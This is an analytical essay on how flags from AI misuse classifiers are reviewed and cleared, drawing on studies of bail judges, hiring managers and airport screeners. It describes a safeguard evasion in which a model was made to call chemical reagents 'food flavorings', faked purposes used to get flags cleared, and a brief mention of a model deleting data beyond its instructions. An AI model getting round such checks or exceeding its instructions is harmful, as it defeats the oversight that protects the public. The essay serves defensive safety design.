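The strongest evidence that people and an algorithm can work well together comes from a randomised trial in another American child protection agency. Grimon and Mills (2025), in *Better Together?*, gave teams of social workers access to a similar risk score for a random selection of the families reported to them. Children in these families had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries than children in the control group. The teams investigated no more families overall, and they did not simply investigate more of those with high scores. Notes from their meetings suggest that the score, which summarised a family's history, left them more time to discuss what had recently changed at home. The gains were largest in complicated cases.

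The trial compared social workers with and without the algorithm, so it shows that the algorithm helped them but does not directly show that they were right to depart from it. Grimon and Mills could not let the algorithm decide alone, for legal and practical reasons. They instead estimated what would have happened if it had, and concluded that the teams probably did better than the algorithm would have.

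Managers who overrode a hiring test more often made worse hires. Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2015), in *Discretion in Hiring*, studied 445 managers at 15 firms that adopted a test for low-skilled service jobs. The test rated applicants green, yellow or red, but managers could make exceptions after reading a CV or holding an interview. Half of the workers left within 99 days, so the main measure of a good hire was how long the person stayed. When a manager's exception rate was one standard deviation higher, that manager's hires stayed 6% to 7% less time.

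Some of these exceptions may not have been real, because the data did not include job offers. A manager who hired a yellow applicant after every green one declined would appear to have ignored the test. Hoffman and colleagues therefore looked at green and yellow applicants whom a manager first passed over for a red one and hired in a later month. These applicants stayed 12% to 14% longer than the red applicants hired before them. The managers might also have accepted shorter stays in exchange for higher productivity, but there was no sign of this at the firms that measured output.

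Bail research is the most useful evidence on why some people override well. American judges decide whether to release defendants before trial. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) examines a city where the law allowed judges to consider only the risk that a defendant would miss court or commit a new crime. An algorithm scored that risk and recommended release or detention. Angelova and colleagues compared each judge's results with what the algorithm would have achieved by releasing the same share of defendants. This separates a judge's skill from leniency, much as d′ separates sensitivity from criterion.

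By this measure, 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm. Their overrides raised the average rate of misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. Nearly 70% of the judges would have done better by picking at random which recommendations to override. But the remaining 10% did better than the algorithm.

The better judges overrode the algorithm about as often as the weaker judges and had similar years of experience. Both groups used the algorithm's information in much the same way, but they differed in how they used other information. In a survey, the better judges said they gave more weight to mental health, drug use and financial resources, while the weaker judges said they gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also gave too much weight to an out-of-state address. After hearing the case of someone arrested for a serious violent crime while on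 release, they detained more low-risk defendants in unrelated cases. A reviewer of AI use who has just dealt with a real attack could easily make the same mistake with the next harmless user.

The judges and managers had extra information, as the first two premises require, but most of them seem to have weighed it badly. A face-to-face interview or hearing supplies many vivid details, few of which predict what a person will do. The records available to call workers in Allegheny County were more useful because they could show directly that a score was wrong. Angelova and colleagues also cite an experiment in which an algorithm's predictions made radiologists more accurate on average only when they also had contextual information. So context can help, but an AI company can't assume that its reviewers will use it well, and can't identify the good reviewers by how often they override.

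Reviewers may also consider how a mistake would affect them. Albright found that when an algorithm recommended leniency, bail judges made lenient decisions 30% to 40% more often in marginal cases, possibly because they could expect less blame if something went wrong. Fear of blame can also make decisions harsher. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) report in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* that judges facing re-election followed more recommendations to detain just before the vote, with little change in misconduct. A reviewer of AI misuse flags who could lose their job over one missed attack, but hears nothing from wrongly blocked users, has a similar reason to uphold flags whatever the evidence.

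### What a stated purpose is worth

An officer can open a bag and inspect its contents without relying on anyone's description of them. Someone using an AI model can easily claim a profession or a motive, and the reviewer often has no way to check whether the claim is true.

How useful a claim is as evidence depends on how often harmless users make it compared with dangerous users. Suppose 30% of the harmless users in the queue say they are researchers. If 30% of the attackers say so too, the claim doesn't help a reviewer tell the two groups apart. If attackers learn that reviewers clear flags for researchers, nearly all attackers will say they are researchers. A reviewer who trusted the claim would then clear 1,500 harmless users and release nearly all of the 90 dangerous requests.

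Trusting the claim is worse than switching the classifier off. With no classifier, the same 90 dangerous requests would get through, but all 5,000 harmless users would avoid a false alarm. Making the claim takes no effort and every attacker knows to do it, but 3,500 of the harmless users don't think to explain themselves, so the reviewer still blocks them.

A user's claim to be doing research may well be useful evidence until attackers learn that it gets flags cleared. A company that studied old conversations could find that people who mention their research are mostly harmless, and conclude that reviewers should trust them. That finding would stop being true once the company acted on it. Density is a different kind of evidence, because cheese stays equally dense when screeners learn to recognise it, although a smuggler may choose a different hiding place.

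Some users make false claims about who they are. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a user who claimed to be a manufacturer in the American defence sector and had Claude help write specifications for a system to intercept torpedoes. Anthropic concluded that the user was associated with a Chinese defence manufacturer that wanted to sell the system to the Chinese navy.

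### Five biology cases with no clear intent

The same report, published in September 2026, describes five cases in which scientists used Claude for research that could lead to either medicines or weapons. Anthropic withheld the names of the institutions and countries, and does not claim that the scientists meant harm.

| Research | Apparent purpose | Context that raised concern | What the biology classifier did |
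|---|---|---|---|
| Chikungunya, a virus spread by mosquitoes | A civilian grant application | The work would take place at a military institute, and the researchers used a platform that evaded Anthropic's regional blocks | Blocked the requests |
| Bird flu | A study of how the virus adapts to mammals | The user hid their location and used an auto-generated name with a privacy-focused email provider | Confined the work to older, weaker models |
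| Orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox | A grant application about weakening a virus | The account had a random email address, and a reseller shared it among more than a dozen customers | Let the work through |
| Animal venoms | New painkillers and antidepressants | The work belonged to a state-supported programme and also covered paralysing toxins | Let most of the work through |
| Bacterial and other toxins | Mostly medical treatments | The user told Claude to keep the toxin's identity vague in progress reports | Let most of the work through |

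Reading the requests more carefully would not have settled what these people intended. In *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, told the New York Times that users do not announce that they want to build a weapon. Harmless explanations are also easy to find, even for research that sounds sinister. Anthropic points out elsewhere that scientists developed captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, by isolating toxic parts of snake venom.

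Even a sincere statement of purpose can be false. Anthropic gives the example of Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme, which employed thousands of scientists, most of whom believed they were doing basic or defensive research. If one of them had told a reviewer that the work was for a vaccine, a test of honesty would not have shown that the statement was false. A reviewer therefore has to ask whether users are in a position to know what their work is for, as well as whether they are telling the truth.

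Much of the context in these cases is weaker evidence than it first appears. Anthropic does not offer Claude in these regions, so anyone there who uses it has to disguise their location or go through a reseller. A scientist working on an ordinary vaccine would do this as readily as one working on a weapon. When Anthropic reviewed 30 days of activity linked to institutions of adversarial states, it found about 35 research efforts, and most were ordinary civilian science.

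Evading the regional blocks was nonetheless enough for a ban, because it breaks Anthropic's terms whatever the purpose. Anthropic gave this as its reason for closing the accounts in the venom and toxin cases, so it could act without deciding what the research was for. That may be a sensible way to enforce rules, but it means the bans do not confirm the suspicions about weapons.

The request to keep a toxin's identity vague is stronger evidence than a claimed profession. A user has an obvious reason to make up a respectable job but no reason to make up a detail that looks bad, so an unflattering detail that slips out is more believable. The request could still be innocent, for example if the user wants to protect unpublished results from rivals.

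In all five cases, context gave Anthropic a reason to be more suspicious, and it never led to a clearance. In three of them, the classifier had let most of the work through, so the investigators were adding flags where it had raised none. The report is therefore good evidence that facts about accounts and institutions can reveal what a classifier misses, but much weaker evidence that they can show a flagged user is harmless.

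Anthropic concluded that a classifier cannot reliably identify intent in highly technical dual-use research. A human reviewer reading the same conversation has the same problem. Anthropic now thinks the only safe way to offer its most advanced biology capabilities is to vet users in advance, partly by checking facts about their accounts and institutions.

### Context that is costly to fake

A fact supports clearing a flag when it is easy for harmless users to provide and hard for attackers. Suppose that 40% of the harmless users in the queue can prove that they work at a recognised laboratory, and 2% of the attackers can. A reviewer who cleared flags only on that proof would free 2,000 users and release about two dangerous requests. This would do more good than harm unless releasing a dangerous request was more than about 1,100 times as bad as blocking a harmless user. The careful reviewer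 in the first table has about the same limit but frees more than twice as many users. If 20% of the attackers had such proof, the limit would fall to about 110.

So the value of the evidence depends almost entirely on how many attackers can obtain it, and that number varies greatly between the kinds of context a reviewer might see.

| Evidence | What an attacker needs to fake it | What it leaves unanswered |
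|---|---|---|
| A stated profession or purpose | Nothing | Whether any of it is true |
| A research plan or grant application | An hour with a capable model | Whether the project exists |
| A long history of ordinary use | Patience, or someone else's account | Who is using the account now |
| An email address at a laboratory | A job there, or a stolen password | What this person is working on |
| Confirmation of the project by the laboratory | A colleague willing to lie | What the laboratory itself intends |

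AI has made some of this evidence easier to produce. A detailed research plan used to show that its author had scientific training and had spent weeks on the project. In the orthopoxvirus case, a customer of the reseller had Claude Opus 5 draft an entire grant application, including the central hypothesis, experiments and statistics, in about an hour. A reviewer who asks a suspicious user for a research plan may receive one that the model wrote.

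An account's history is also less informative than it seems. The orthopoxvirus account exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude within days, on behalf of unrelated customers. Ordinary questions from most of them would have misled a reviewer about the one who wanted help with a poxvirus. The chikungunya platform sent its traffic through a service that kept no record of the content, so a reviewer would have had no history to read.

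An attacker can have evidence that is hard to fake and seems a good reason to clear a cybersecurity flag. One example is a record of "bug bounties", which many companies pay to people who find and report weaknesses in their software. The September report describes a hacker who claimed to have earned bounties of $2,000 and $5,000 from two companies that the same hacker had broken into and extorted. If the claim was true, the payments proved skill and honest work on those reports, but not honest intentions on the next request.

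The evidence also has to address the concern behind the flag. Proof that the chikungunya researchers worked where they said they did would have confirmed the link to a military institute, which was the main reason for concern. For the student who wants help with a virus culture for a vaccine, a university email address shows only access to a university account. A supervisor's confirmation that the project needs this culture would be much better evidence, provided the reviewer found the supervisor's contact details independently of the student.

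## Taking the clearance decision away from the first reviewer

A reviewer who can't get evidence such as a supervisor's confirmation has only the flagged item to go on. An organisation can still let that reviewer clear flags, as airports do when screeners resolve alarms on the screen, or it can require a further check for every flag. The value of that check depends on whether it is a different kind of test. A swab for explosives measures something that an X-ray image does not contain, but a second classifier may be given the same text as the first.

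### Sending every alarm to secondary search

Hättenschwiler, Sterchi and colleagues (2018), in *Automation in airport security X-ray screening of cabin baggage*, ran two experiments with screeners at two international airports. They compared screening without software, on-screen alarm resolution, and an automated decision, in which any alarm sends the bag to secondary search. Screeners and software together detected explosives best under the automated decision. False alarms were slightly more common, but Hättenschwiler and colleagues thought an airport could cope with them.

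Experienced screeners were already good at finding complete bombs, so the software helped them only with bare explosives. Screeners with less than a year on the job found many more of both with its help. The two groups also differed in their familiarity with such software, so experience may not explain the whole difference.

On-screen resolution can do much worse when the image is hard to read. Most airports make passengers take laptops out of their bags because a laptop hides the parts of a bomb built into it, and a full bag makes them even harder to find. Huegli, Merks and Schwaninger (2022), in *Benefits of Decision Support Systems in Relation to Task Difficulty*, tested what happens when electronics are left in the bag. Their results come from 98 professional screeners who each judged 384 images. Of these, 16 contained a bomb, 16 a gun and 16 a knife, all built into laptops or other electrical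 goods such as speakerphones and kettles.

One group of screeners saw the devices in separate trays and had no software. A second group also saw them in trays but had software that framed possible explosives. A third had the same software but saw the devices inside bags. The software framed 12 of the 16 bombs and raised 34 false alarms. The experimenters told the screeners its hit and false alarm rates beforehand.

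| | Devices in trays | Devices in bags |
|---|---|---|
| True alarms that screeners upheld | 58% | 46% |
| False alarms that screeners upheld | 13% | 8% |
| Bombs without an alarm that screeners found | 40% | 18% |
| All bombs found, with on-screen resolution | 54% | 39% |
| All bombs found, if every alarm led to a search | 85% | 80% |
| Harmless items searched, with on-screen resolution | 9% | 4% |
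| Harmless items searched, if every alarm led to a search | 18% | 13% |

The first three rows are reported results, and the other four are estimates from the reported averages. The estimates assume that secondary search finds every bomb and that screeners would treat bags without an alarm as they did in the experiment.

The software alone caught 75% of the bombs, so giving screeners the final say made detection worse. With devices in bags, screeners did better than chance, upholding true alarms almost six times as often as false ones. But they needed so much evidence to uphold an alarm that about one in six of the flagged bags they cleared contained a bomb. A clearance reduced the odds of a bomb by only about 40%, which is a poor basis for letting a bag onto an aircraft.

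Huegli and colleagues recommend that airports with suitable machines let passengers leave devices in their bags and clearly instruct screeners to send every bag that triggers an alarm to secondary search, rather than clear it themselves. Screeners should still inspect the images of other bags and flag any that look suspicious, because the machines miss some bombs.

For checked bags, Hättenschwiler, Merks and Schwaninger (2018) suggest a milder remedy in *Airport security X-ray screening of hold baggage*. They think a set protocol for resolving alarms on the screen could improve detection with three-dimensional images. A protocol might stop a screener from clearing a bag on a vague impression, but it can't supply information that the image lacks.

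The experiment can't show how much the software helped or hurt on the hardest images, because no group saw devices in bags without it. Huegli and colleagues blame over-reliance for the misses among bombs that had no alarm, but there were only four of these in each condition, and they may simply have been hard to see. The software did not affect how well screeners found guns and knives. This doesn't contradict the later finding that misplaced alarms distract screeners, because the software never raised an alarm on a bag that held a gun or knife.

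### What the extra searches cost

With devices in bags, automatic referral would find about 40 more of every 100 bombs and search about 9 more of every 100 harmless bags. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how rare bombs are. If one bag in a million held such a bomb, each additional bomb found would require roughly 230,000 extra searches. At three minutes per search, that is about 11,500 hours, or six to seven years of one officer's work. Most people would accept that much work to save an aircraft. If one bag in a billion held a bomb, each additional find would require a thousand times as many searches, and an airport might reasonably want a better machine first.

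The prevalence and the three minutes are invented. The experiment timed only the decision at the screen, but automatic referral adds work after that, when an officer swabs and opens the bag. The paper is also inconsistent about the screen times. According to its results section, screeners took longer over harmless images when devices were in bags, but according to its discussion there was no such delay. Leaving devices in bags does save time earlier, because passengers unpack less and the machine has fewer trays to scan.

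Automatic referral sends fewer harmless bags for further inspection when machines raise fewer false alarms. Manufacturers and airports told Huegli and colleagues in 2020 that scanners based on computed tomography could soon have false alarm rates below 5%, about half the rate in the experiment. Screeners who resolve alarms on screen would then have fewer false alarms to clear, but they could still mistakenly clear just as many bombs.

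### What could serve as secondary search for a request

An AI company could look for new evidence about a flagged request in several places, although some of the obvious candidates provide very little.

A slower, stronger model may interpret the request better than the first classifier did. But if the request is a clear question about growing a virus, reading it more carefully doesn't reveal who asked it or why. The answer to the request is more useful to review, because it would contain any dangerous information. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) describes how Anthropic's earlier safeguards judged questions and answers separately. Attackers got past them by having the model call chemical reagents "food flavorings", so the answer looked innocent on its own.

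The newer classifier reads the question and the answer together while the model is still writing the answer. Red-teamers, whom the company pays to attack its safeguards, found two serious weaknesses in this version in 226,000 attempts, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the old one. That is about half the rate, but with so few weaknesses found, the difference could easily be chance. Reading the two together is still a sound idea, and OpenAI's check on paused answers relies on the same kind of evidence.

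An account's history can reveal a purpose that no single request does. Channel Insider's *OpenAI Challenges Anthropic’s Data Retention Approach With a Privacy-Focused Alternative* gives the example of someone who asks about a weakness in a company's software, and in a later conversation asks about remote access or what security tools can detect. Each question might be harmless, but together they are more worrying. Checking the account's history is more like secondary search than a second reading is. However, the AI company has to keep the conversations to do this, and many business customers object.

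Asking the user what the request is for is quick and easy, but an attacker will have an answer ready. OpenAI does let users decide in cases where the suspect is the model rather than the user. It monitors Astra for signs that the model is exceeding its instructions, for example by deleting data that nobody asked it to delete. The monitor can pause the conversation, and in some products the user can read an explanation and decide whether the model should continue. This makes sense because the user is the likely victim and knows what the instructions meant.

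Fallback to a weaker model produces no evidence, but it changes the decision about whether to clear a flag because it makes a false alarm less harmful. Suppose that missing a dangerous request is 1,000 times as bad as refusing a harmless one, and that an answer from the weaker model is only a tenth as bad for a harmless user as a refusal. A miss is then 10,000 times as bad as a false alarm, so a reviewer needs evidence ten times as strong to clear the flag. But the weaker model may also help an attacker. If it does half as much damage as the stronger one, upholding a correct flag prevents only half the harm, and the ratio falls to 5,000.

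OpenAI has a similar measure for whole accounts. It trained Astra with a second, more cautious limit on what the model will answer, and can switch that limit on for users it considers high-risk. Those users keep the same model, but it refuses more of the requests that could serve either good or bad ends. Like fallback, this lets a company act on a suspicion without settling it. But a harmless user may stay under the stricter limit indefinitely, because nobody has to decide whether the suspicion was right.

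### Two classifiers in a row

The two-stage checks at Anthropic and OpenAI save money, because a large model doesn't have to examine every request. In the system that Cunningham and colleagues describe, the first stage is a linear probe, a simple formula that estimates how harmful a conversation is from the activations the protected model has already computed. It costs almost nothing to run. When the probe's score passes a threshold, a separate language model examines the conversation, and the system combines the two scores:

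final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

The language model therefore can't clear a flag alone. If the probe is confident enough, the system blocks the conversation even when the language model's output casts doubt on the flag. The airport equivalent would be counting the screener's opinion for slightly less than half of the decision and the machine's reading for the rest.

Anthropic ran this system in the background on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in December 2025. The probe sent about 5.5% of the traffic to the language model, and the full system would have refused 0.05%, so the language model would have cleared about 109 of every 110 requests it received. The probe can be set to flag this many requests because a flag only leads to another check.

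The 0.05% refusal rate also limits the false alarm rate, because even if every refusal were a mistake, the system would have blocked hardly more than 0.05% of harmless requests. Cunningham and colleagues compare it with 0.38% for Anthropic's original system. But their own version of that older design refused only 0.073%, so most of the drop from 0.38% did not come from adding a second step. The clearer gain is in computing power, since the new system needs only 3.5% as much as the older design. Attackers found only one serious weakness in it in 1,736 hours.

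### How shared mistakes weaken the second check

The earlier example, in which a second classifier cut 5,000 false flags to 25 and raised the PPV to 76%, assumed that the two classifiers made independent mistakes. Suppose instead that both always misread a share c of the harmless requests that the first one flags. These might be questions from medical students that use the same vocabulary as a weapons programme. If the second classifier wrongly flags 0.5% of the rest, the number of false flags left is

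5,000 × [c + (1 − c) × 0.005]

The second classifier still upholds 81 of the 90 correct flags, so the PPV depends on c as follows.

| Share of false flags that both classifiers always make | False flags left | PPV |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 25 | 76% |
| 1% | 75 | 52% |
| 5% | 274 | 23% |
| 20% | 1,020 | 7% |
| 50% | 2,513 | 3% |

If the classifiers share one false flag in 20, the PPV falls from 76% to 23%. Making the second classifier more accurate on the remaining requests hardly helps. If 20% of false flags are shared, eliminating all of the second classifier's other false alarms would only reduce the number of false flags from 1,020 to 1,000.

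A cruder test can do better if it makes different mistakes. Suppose it upholds only 80% of the correct flags and wrongly upholds 1% of the rest, twice the previous rate, but shares only 5% of the first classifier's false flags. It would leave about 298 false flags and 72 correct ones, for a PPV of 19% instead of 7%. It would also miss nine more attacks, so although it sorts flags better, it isn't necessarily the better safeguard. Airports get much the same benefit from swabs, which can clear cheese that is as dense as an explosive because it doesn't leave the same residue.

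Shared misses do no extra harm when both classifiers must object before the system blocks a request, because an attack that fools the first has already got through. When either classifier can block a request alone, the second is there to catch what the first misses, and it can't do that where the two share blind spots. The same applies to a screener who inspects bags that raised no alarm.

Cunningham and colleagues found some evidence that the mistakes of a probe and a language model are more independent than those of two language models. On about 7,000 exchanges from red-teaming, the scores of the probe and the small classifier were less closely correlated than those of two separate classifiers. Combining the probe with the small classifier also stopped more attacks than combining the two classifiers, and used less compute. This is encouraging because the probe was trained on the same kind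 of data as the others and differs mainly in its input.

The test is weaker evidence about false alarms, because it used attacks and not ordinary requests. The probe alone flagged more harmless scientific questions than the classifiers did. Cunningham and colleagues also chose the weights for each combination using the same attacks they tested it on, which probably made every combination look somewhat better than it would on new attacks.

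OpenAI's topic filter flags biology content, and the reasoning model behind it flags dangerous content within that topic, which should also make their mistakes less alike. In its 2025 safety report on ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that carries out tasks on a computer, OpenAI reported that the filter caught 96% of biology content. The reasoning model caught 83.8% of the dangerous content in a deliberately difficult test, and 64.7% of its flags were correct.

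If both hit rates applied to the same requests, the whole system would catch between 80% and 84% of the dangerous ones. It would catch 84% if the reasoning model would have missed everything the filter missed, and 80% if the reasoning model would have caught all of it. OpenAI's later models may do better. In its 2026 system card for GPT-5.6, OpenAI reports an early hit rate of 93.5% on key prompts that red-teamers used while attempting six tasks related to new biological threats, but that was a different test, so comparing the results doesn't measure progress.

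OpenAI also trains its models to refuse dangerous biology requests. This training is separate from that of its classifiers but has the same aim. It should help, but a disguised request may still fool every safeguard that relies on the conversation alone. Evidence from outside the conversation, such as whether a laboratory has approved the experiment, does not have this weakness.

### When the customer's own staff review the flags

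Some of that outside evidence is available only to the user's employer. In September 2026, Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which lets a business customer keep its records of Claude use in its own cloud storage, under its own encryption keys. Anthropic's automated systems search a rolling window of this data for stolen login details and signs of serious misuse, such as attempts to develop cyberattacks or biological weapons. They send any flags directly to the customer's staff, and nobody at Anthropic has to review them. The arrangement covers monitoring over time and does not change how the model behaves, so the classifiers should still block individual requests as before.

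Many businesses understood why Anthropic keeps Fable traffic for 30 days but could not accept the policy. According to Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, these businesses have rules restricting who may see material such as privileged legal documents or drug-safety reports, and their own staff already have the necessary training and clearance. Without an arrangement that uses those staff, the businesses would have to do without the model or use it with no monitoring across sessions.

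The customer's staff may also be better placed to judge a flag. Suppose an employee at a bank asks Claude to look for ways into the bank's payment system. Anthropic can't easily tell a planned security test from an attack, but the bank can check facts that an attacker would find hard to fake. It can check whether it ordered a test, speak to the employee's manager, and ask the employee whether they sent the requests, in case their account was stolen.

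The bank also has a strong reason to get that decision right, because it would be the victim. An organization's interests are a less reliable guide when the harm would fall on other people. A drug company that cleared a flag on a valuable research project would keep the project running, while the public would bear most of the risk if the work was dangerous. The company might give a miss less weight than society would, and clear flags that an outsider would uphold. Even honest staff might do this, because they know and like the researcher or want to avoid the trouble that a confirmed flag would cause.

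Insiders are a further problem. The person misusing Claude might work in the security team that receives the flags, or might be a senior manager whom the team is reluctant to question. In the worst case, the whole organisation is a front. *Enterprise Frontier Safeguards* says that Anthropic will check whether applicants are eligible, which should keep out some fronts, but checking an organisation reveals little about each of its employees.

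Each customer also sees only its own flags. An attacker with stolen accounts at five companies could split the work among them, and no company's staff would see all of it. Anthropic argues that it has to connect activity across time and accounts to detect sophisticated misuse, which is harder if the records are stored separately and the flags go to separate teams. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* adds that Anthropic has not disclosed the length of the monitoring window. An attacker who waited longer than the window between requests might escape notice even within one company.

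Dividing the flags among customers also gives each reviewer less experience. Suppose 5,090 flags, 90 of them correct, are spread at random over 300 customers. Each customer receives about 17 flags, and roughly three-quarters of customers receive no correct ones. Staff at those customers could clear every flag for months without making a mistake, and learn to expect every flag to be false. A central team would see all 90 correct flags and could learn what they have in common. Large banks can probably afford specialists to make up for this, but Help Net Security points out that each customer now has to staff its own queue of alerts, and many firms will give the job to people who have other work.

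OpenAI divides the task differently, between its own staff and the customer. *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes Private Safety Processing, a system the company was testing with early customers in August. OpenAI's staff can't read the customer's conversations, but they receive the category and severity of each alert and can use them to decide on enforcement. The customer investigates using its own records and can share information with OpenAI to appeal.

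Letting OpenAI decide keeps the decision away from people with an interest in clearing the flag. It could also let OpenAI notice that several customers had received similar alerts in the same week. But unless the customer chooses to share more, OpenAI has only a category and a severity level to act on, which is less information than even the first classifier had. A customer with an innocent explanation has good reason to share it, so silence is some evidence against a customer, although a law firm might be unable to reveal even an innocent file.

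Who should make the clearance decision depends on who would be harmed by a wrong one. When a flag suggests a stolen account, the customer's own staff should usually decide, because the customer has the relevant facts and the strongest motive to act on them. When a flag suggests work on a biological weapon, the customer may still have the best facts, but someone outside the company should decide whether they are enough to clear the flag.

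## Personal discretion and clearance in advance

The organisation also has to choose how much freedom to give whoever makes the clearance decision. Suppose a bank's security tester asks an AI model to write an exploit (code that takes advantage of a software weakness), and a classifier flags the request. A reviewer with full discretion reads the case and clears the flag if that seems right. A reviewer bound by written criteria clears it only if, for example, the bank has confirmed the test in writing. Under an exemption, the organisation vets the bank's testing team beforehand and loosens the classifier for them so that it doesn't flag the request.

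A reviewer with full discretion judges the request itself. Written criteria apply an earlier judgement about a type of request, and an exemption applies an earlier judgement about a group of people. Judging in advance leaves more time to gather evidence, but it can't take account of what a particular request contains.

### How airport staff bend the rules

Airport security staff use a good deal of discretion in practice, even though rules prescribe most of what they do. Most of the evidence comes from BEMOSA (Behavioral Modeling for Security in Airports), an EU-funded research project. *Airport security*, by Kirschenbaum, Mariani and colleagues, describes the project's fieldwork at several large European airports. The researchers observed employees from many departments and occupations, turned more than 700 observations into short scripts of what happened, and looked for repeated patterns.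 They found that both formal rules and informal factors influenced security decisions.

The project also surveyed staff. Kirschenbaum, Lubasz and Rapaport conclude in *Employees Compliance to Security Regulations* that low compliance with rules is very common among security employees, both in daily routine and in a crisis. Security Magazine (2011) reported a similar early result, that staff did not rely primarily on procedures in emergencies. BEMOSA (2013) later wrote that "a large proportion" of security decisions did not comply with the rules. This is hard to interpret because failing to comply could mean anything from skipping a form to skipping a search for explosives.

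The pressure comes partly from passengers, who negotiate their way through security, and partly from the airport's need to make money, which depends on keeping people moving. BEMOSA treats rule-bending as a symptom of that commercial need. Staff were also more willing to use security technology they trusted, much as screeners in the laboratory followed alarms less often when most were false.

Kirschenbaum, Lubasz and Rapaport found that groups were more likely than individuals to follow the rules, and they recommend that managers encourage staff to consult each other. Perhaps people find it harder to justify an exception to colleagues than to themselves. But staff may consult each other mainly about serious cases, in which they would have followed the rules anyway.

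*Security profiling of airport employees* sorts staff into "adaptive" employees, who are likely to bend rules; "social interactive" employees, who rely mainly on group decisions; and "compliant bureaucratic" employees, who keep to the regulations. A passenger's chance of getting an exception may therefore depend on who is on duty.

These findings concern compliance rather than security. A screener who breaks a rule may make a better decision than the one the rule required, as the best bail judges did when they overrode an algorithm. Finding out whether rule-bending helps would require comparing the threats missed by staff who bend rules with those missed by staff who don't. Real threats are too rare for that comparison, so it would need covert tests.

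### Necessary exceptions and habits

A sympathetic reading of the fieldwork is that staff bend rules because no rule can cover every case. BEMOSA tends towards this reading, and criticises security planners who treat employees and passengers as "cogs in a well-oiled mass processing machine". A rule written for the typical passenger will sometimes require a pointless search, and will sometimes let through a person whom an experienced officer can see is behaving strangely. A ban on all discretion would prevent the officer from using that knowledge in both cases.

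The less sympathetic reading is that small exceptions become the norm. BEMOSA (2012) discusses an American airport where the TSA took action against staff who had not done random secondary checks. The case involved about 15% of the roughly 280 TSA employees there, or around 42 people, so the failure was not limited to one tired officer. A TSA spokesman said that travellers' safety had never been at risk, but BEMOSA questions the logic of this claim.

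The spokesman was nearly right about any single check. A random check on one passenger will almost certainly find nothing, so skipping it does almost no harm. But random checks work mainly because nobody can be sure of avoiding one, and that protection disappears if staff skip them whenever the queue is long.

This kind of drift is hard to notice because threats are rare. Suppose someone reviewing AI flags will clear any case that is at most 5% riskier than the riskiest one they have already cleared without trouble. Each step is easy to defend. If the reviewer takes the largest step each time, after 50 steps they are clearing cases more than 11 times as risky as the one they started from (1.05⁵⁰ ≈ 11.5). If that starting case had a 1 in 100,000 chance of being dangerous, the last has a chance of about 1 in 8,700. The chance that any of the 50 was dangerous is still only about 0.2%, so the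 reviewer will almost certainly have had no reason to stop.

Written criteria slow this down because the reviewer compares each case with a fixed text rather than with the last exception. The criteria can also change, and sometimes they should. When Anthropic revised the rules for Fable's biology classifier, it consulted experts and tested the result, neither of which happens when a reviewer starts clearing the same requests out of habit.

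Punishment is a crude way to stop the drift. BEMOSA predicted that TSA staff would tighten security out of fear for their jobs, which would lengthen queues and cost the airport revenue. Fear of dismissal would also make AI reviewers stricter. Asking reviewers to explain each exception to a colleague would be gentler, and the surveys provide at least some support for it.

### PreCheck and the passenger an officer recognised

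In 2011 the TSA began to make some of these exceptions official. Its PreCheck programme offers lighter, "expedited" screening to passengers it considers low-risk. According to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, the aim was to judge passengers' risk before they travelled and concentrate resources on the riskier ones. Passengers in the pilot kept their shoes, jackets and belts on, and left laptops and liquids in their bags.

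Passengers could reach the lighter lane in several ways. Some were on PreCheck lists, for example because the TSA had approved their applications. The lists covered about 5.6 million people by April 2014, according to Vicinanzo. The agency also used an algorithm to score the risk of passengers who had not applied. A third route, Managed Inclusion, admitted passengers whom nobody had judged low-risk before they reached the airport. Use of lighter screening grew by about 300% from October 2013, as the TSA introduced the risk scores, expanded Managed Inclusion and brought PreCheck to more airports. Much of this growth therefore came from people who had never asked for vetting.

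A well-known failure followed, which Homeland Security Today's *Bipartisan Legislation Would Address Vulnerabilities in TSA Expedited Screening* describes. A former member of a domestic terrorist group, convicted of murder and of crimes involving explosives, travelled through PreCheck. An officer checking boarding passes recognised the traveller and alerted a supervisor, who told the officer to take no action and let the traveller continue through the PreCheck lane. A whistleblower reported the case, and the Inspector General of the Department of Homeland Security investigated it.

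The traveller had not got PreCheck through the application programme or Managed Inclusion, so the mark on the boarding pass apparently came from the automated risk assessment. The officer knew something that the assessment had missed or given no weight, and tried to act on it. The supervisor may have been following the rules, since the boarding pass was valid. As in the European surveys, consulting a colleague led to compliance, which was the problem in this case.

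The case suggests that staff should be free to suspend an exemption on the spot. Sending PreCheck passengers to the standard lane delays them by only a few minutes, so an organisation needs much less evidence to let staff add a check than to let them remove one, and it can allow only additions.

### Managed Inclusion

Managed Inclusion replaced advance vetting with a real-time assessment at the airport, which relied partly on dogs trained to detect explosives. In December 2014, GAO found that the TSA had tested individual parts of this process but never how well the whole worked. There was some doubt about the parts too, since GAO had recommended in January 2013 that the TSA assess its dog teams comprehensively, as Homeland Security Today noted.

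Testing the parts separately reveals little about how well the whole works if the parts tend to miss the same people. It also doesn't show what happens when staff combine the parts under pressure. At a U.S. House hearing, a speaker who wanted PreCheck to grow said that expanding it through Managed Inclusion might increase the risk to aviation.

The TSA then adjusted the algorithm that scores passengers and limited Managed Inclusion to airports with dog teams, according to GAO's *Aviation Security* (2016). AMU Edge reports that these changes cut the number of people who received lighter screening by 20%. In December 2014 the TSA had plans to test the whole process, and in June 2016 it was still developing those plans.

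### When a lighter lane catches more attackers

The security argument for PreCheck is that time saved on low-risk passengers lets staff search the others better. Let S be the share of attackers that a checkpoint catches when everyone gets standard screening. After it opens a lighter lane, it catches a share L of the attackers who use that lane and a share E of the rest, who now get more attention. If a is the share of attackers who get into the lighter lane, the checkpoint catches

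aL + (1 − a)E

of all attackers. This is more than S only if

a < (E − S) / (E − L)

If S is 80%, L is 60% and E is 85%, the lighter lane improves detection only if it admits fewer than one in five attackers.
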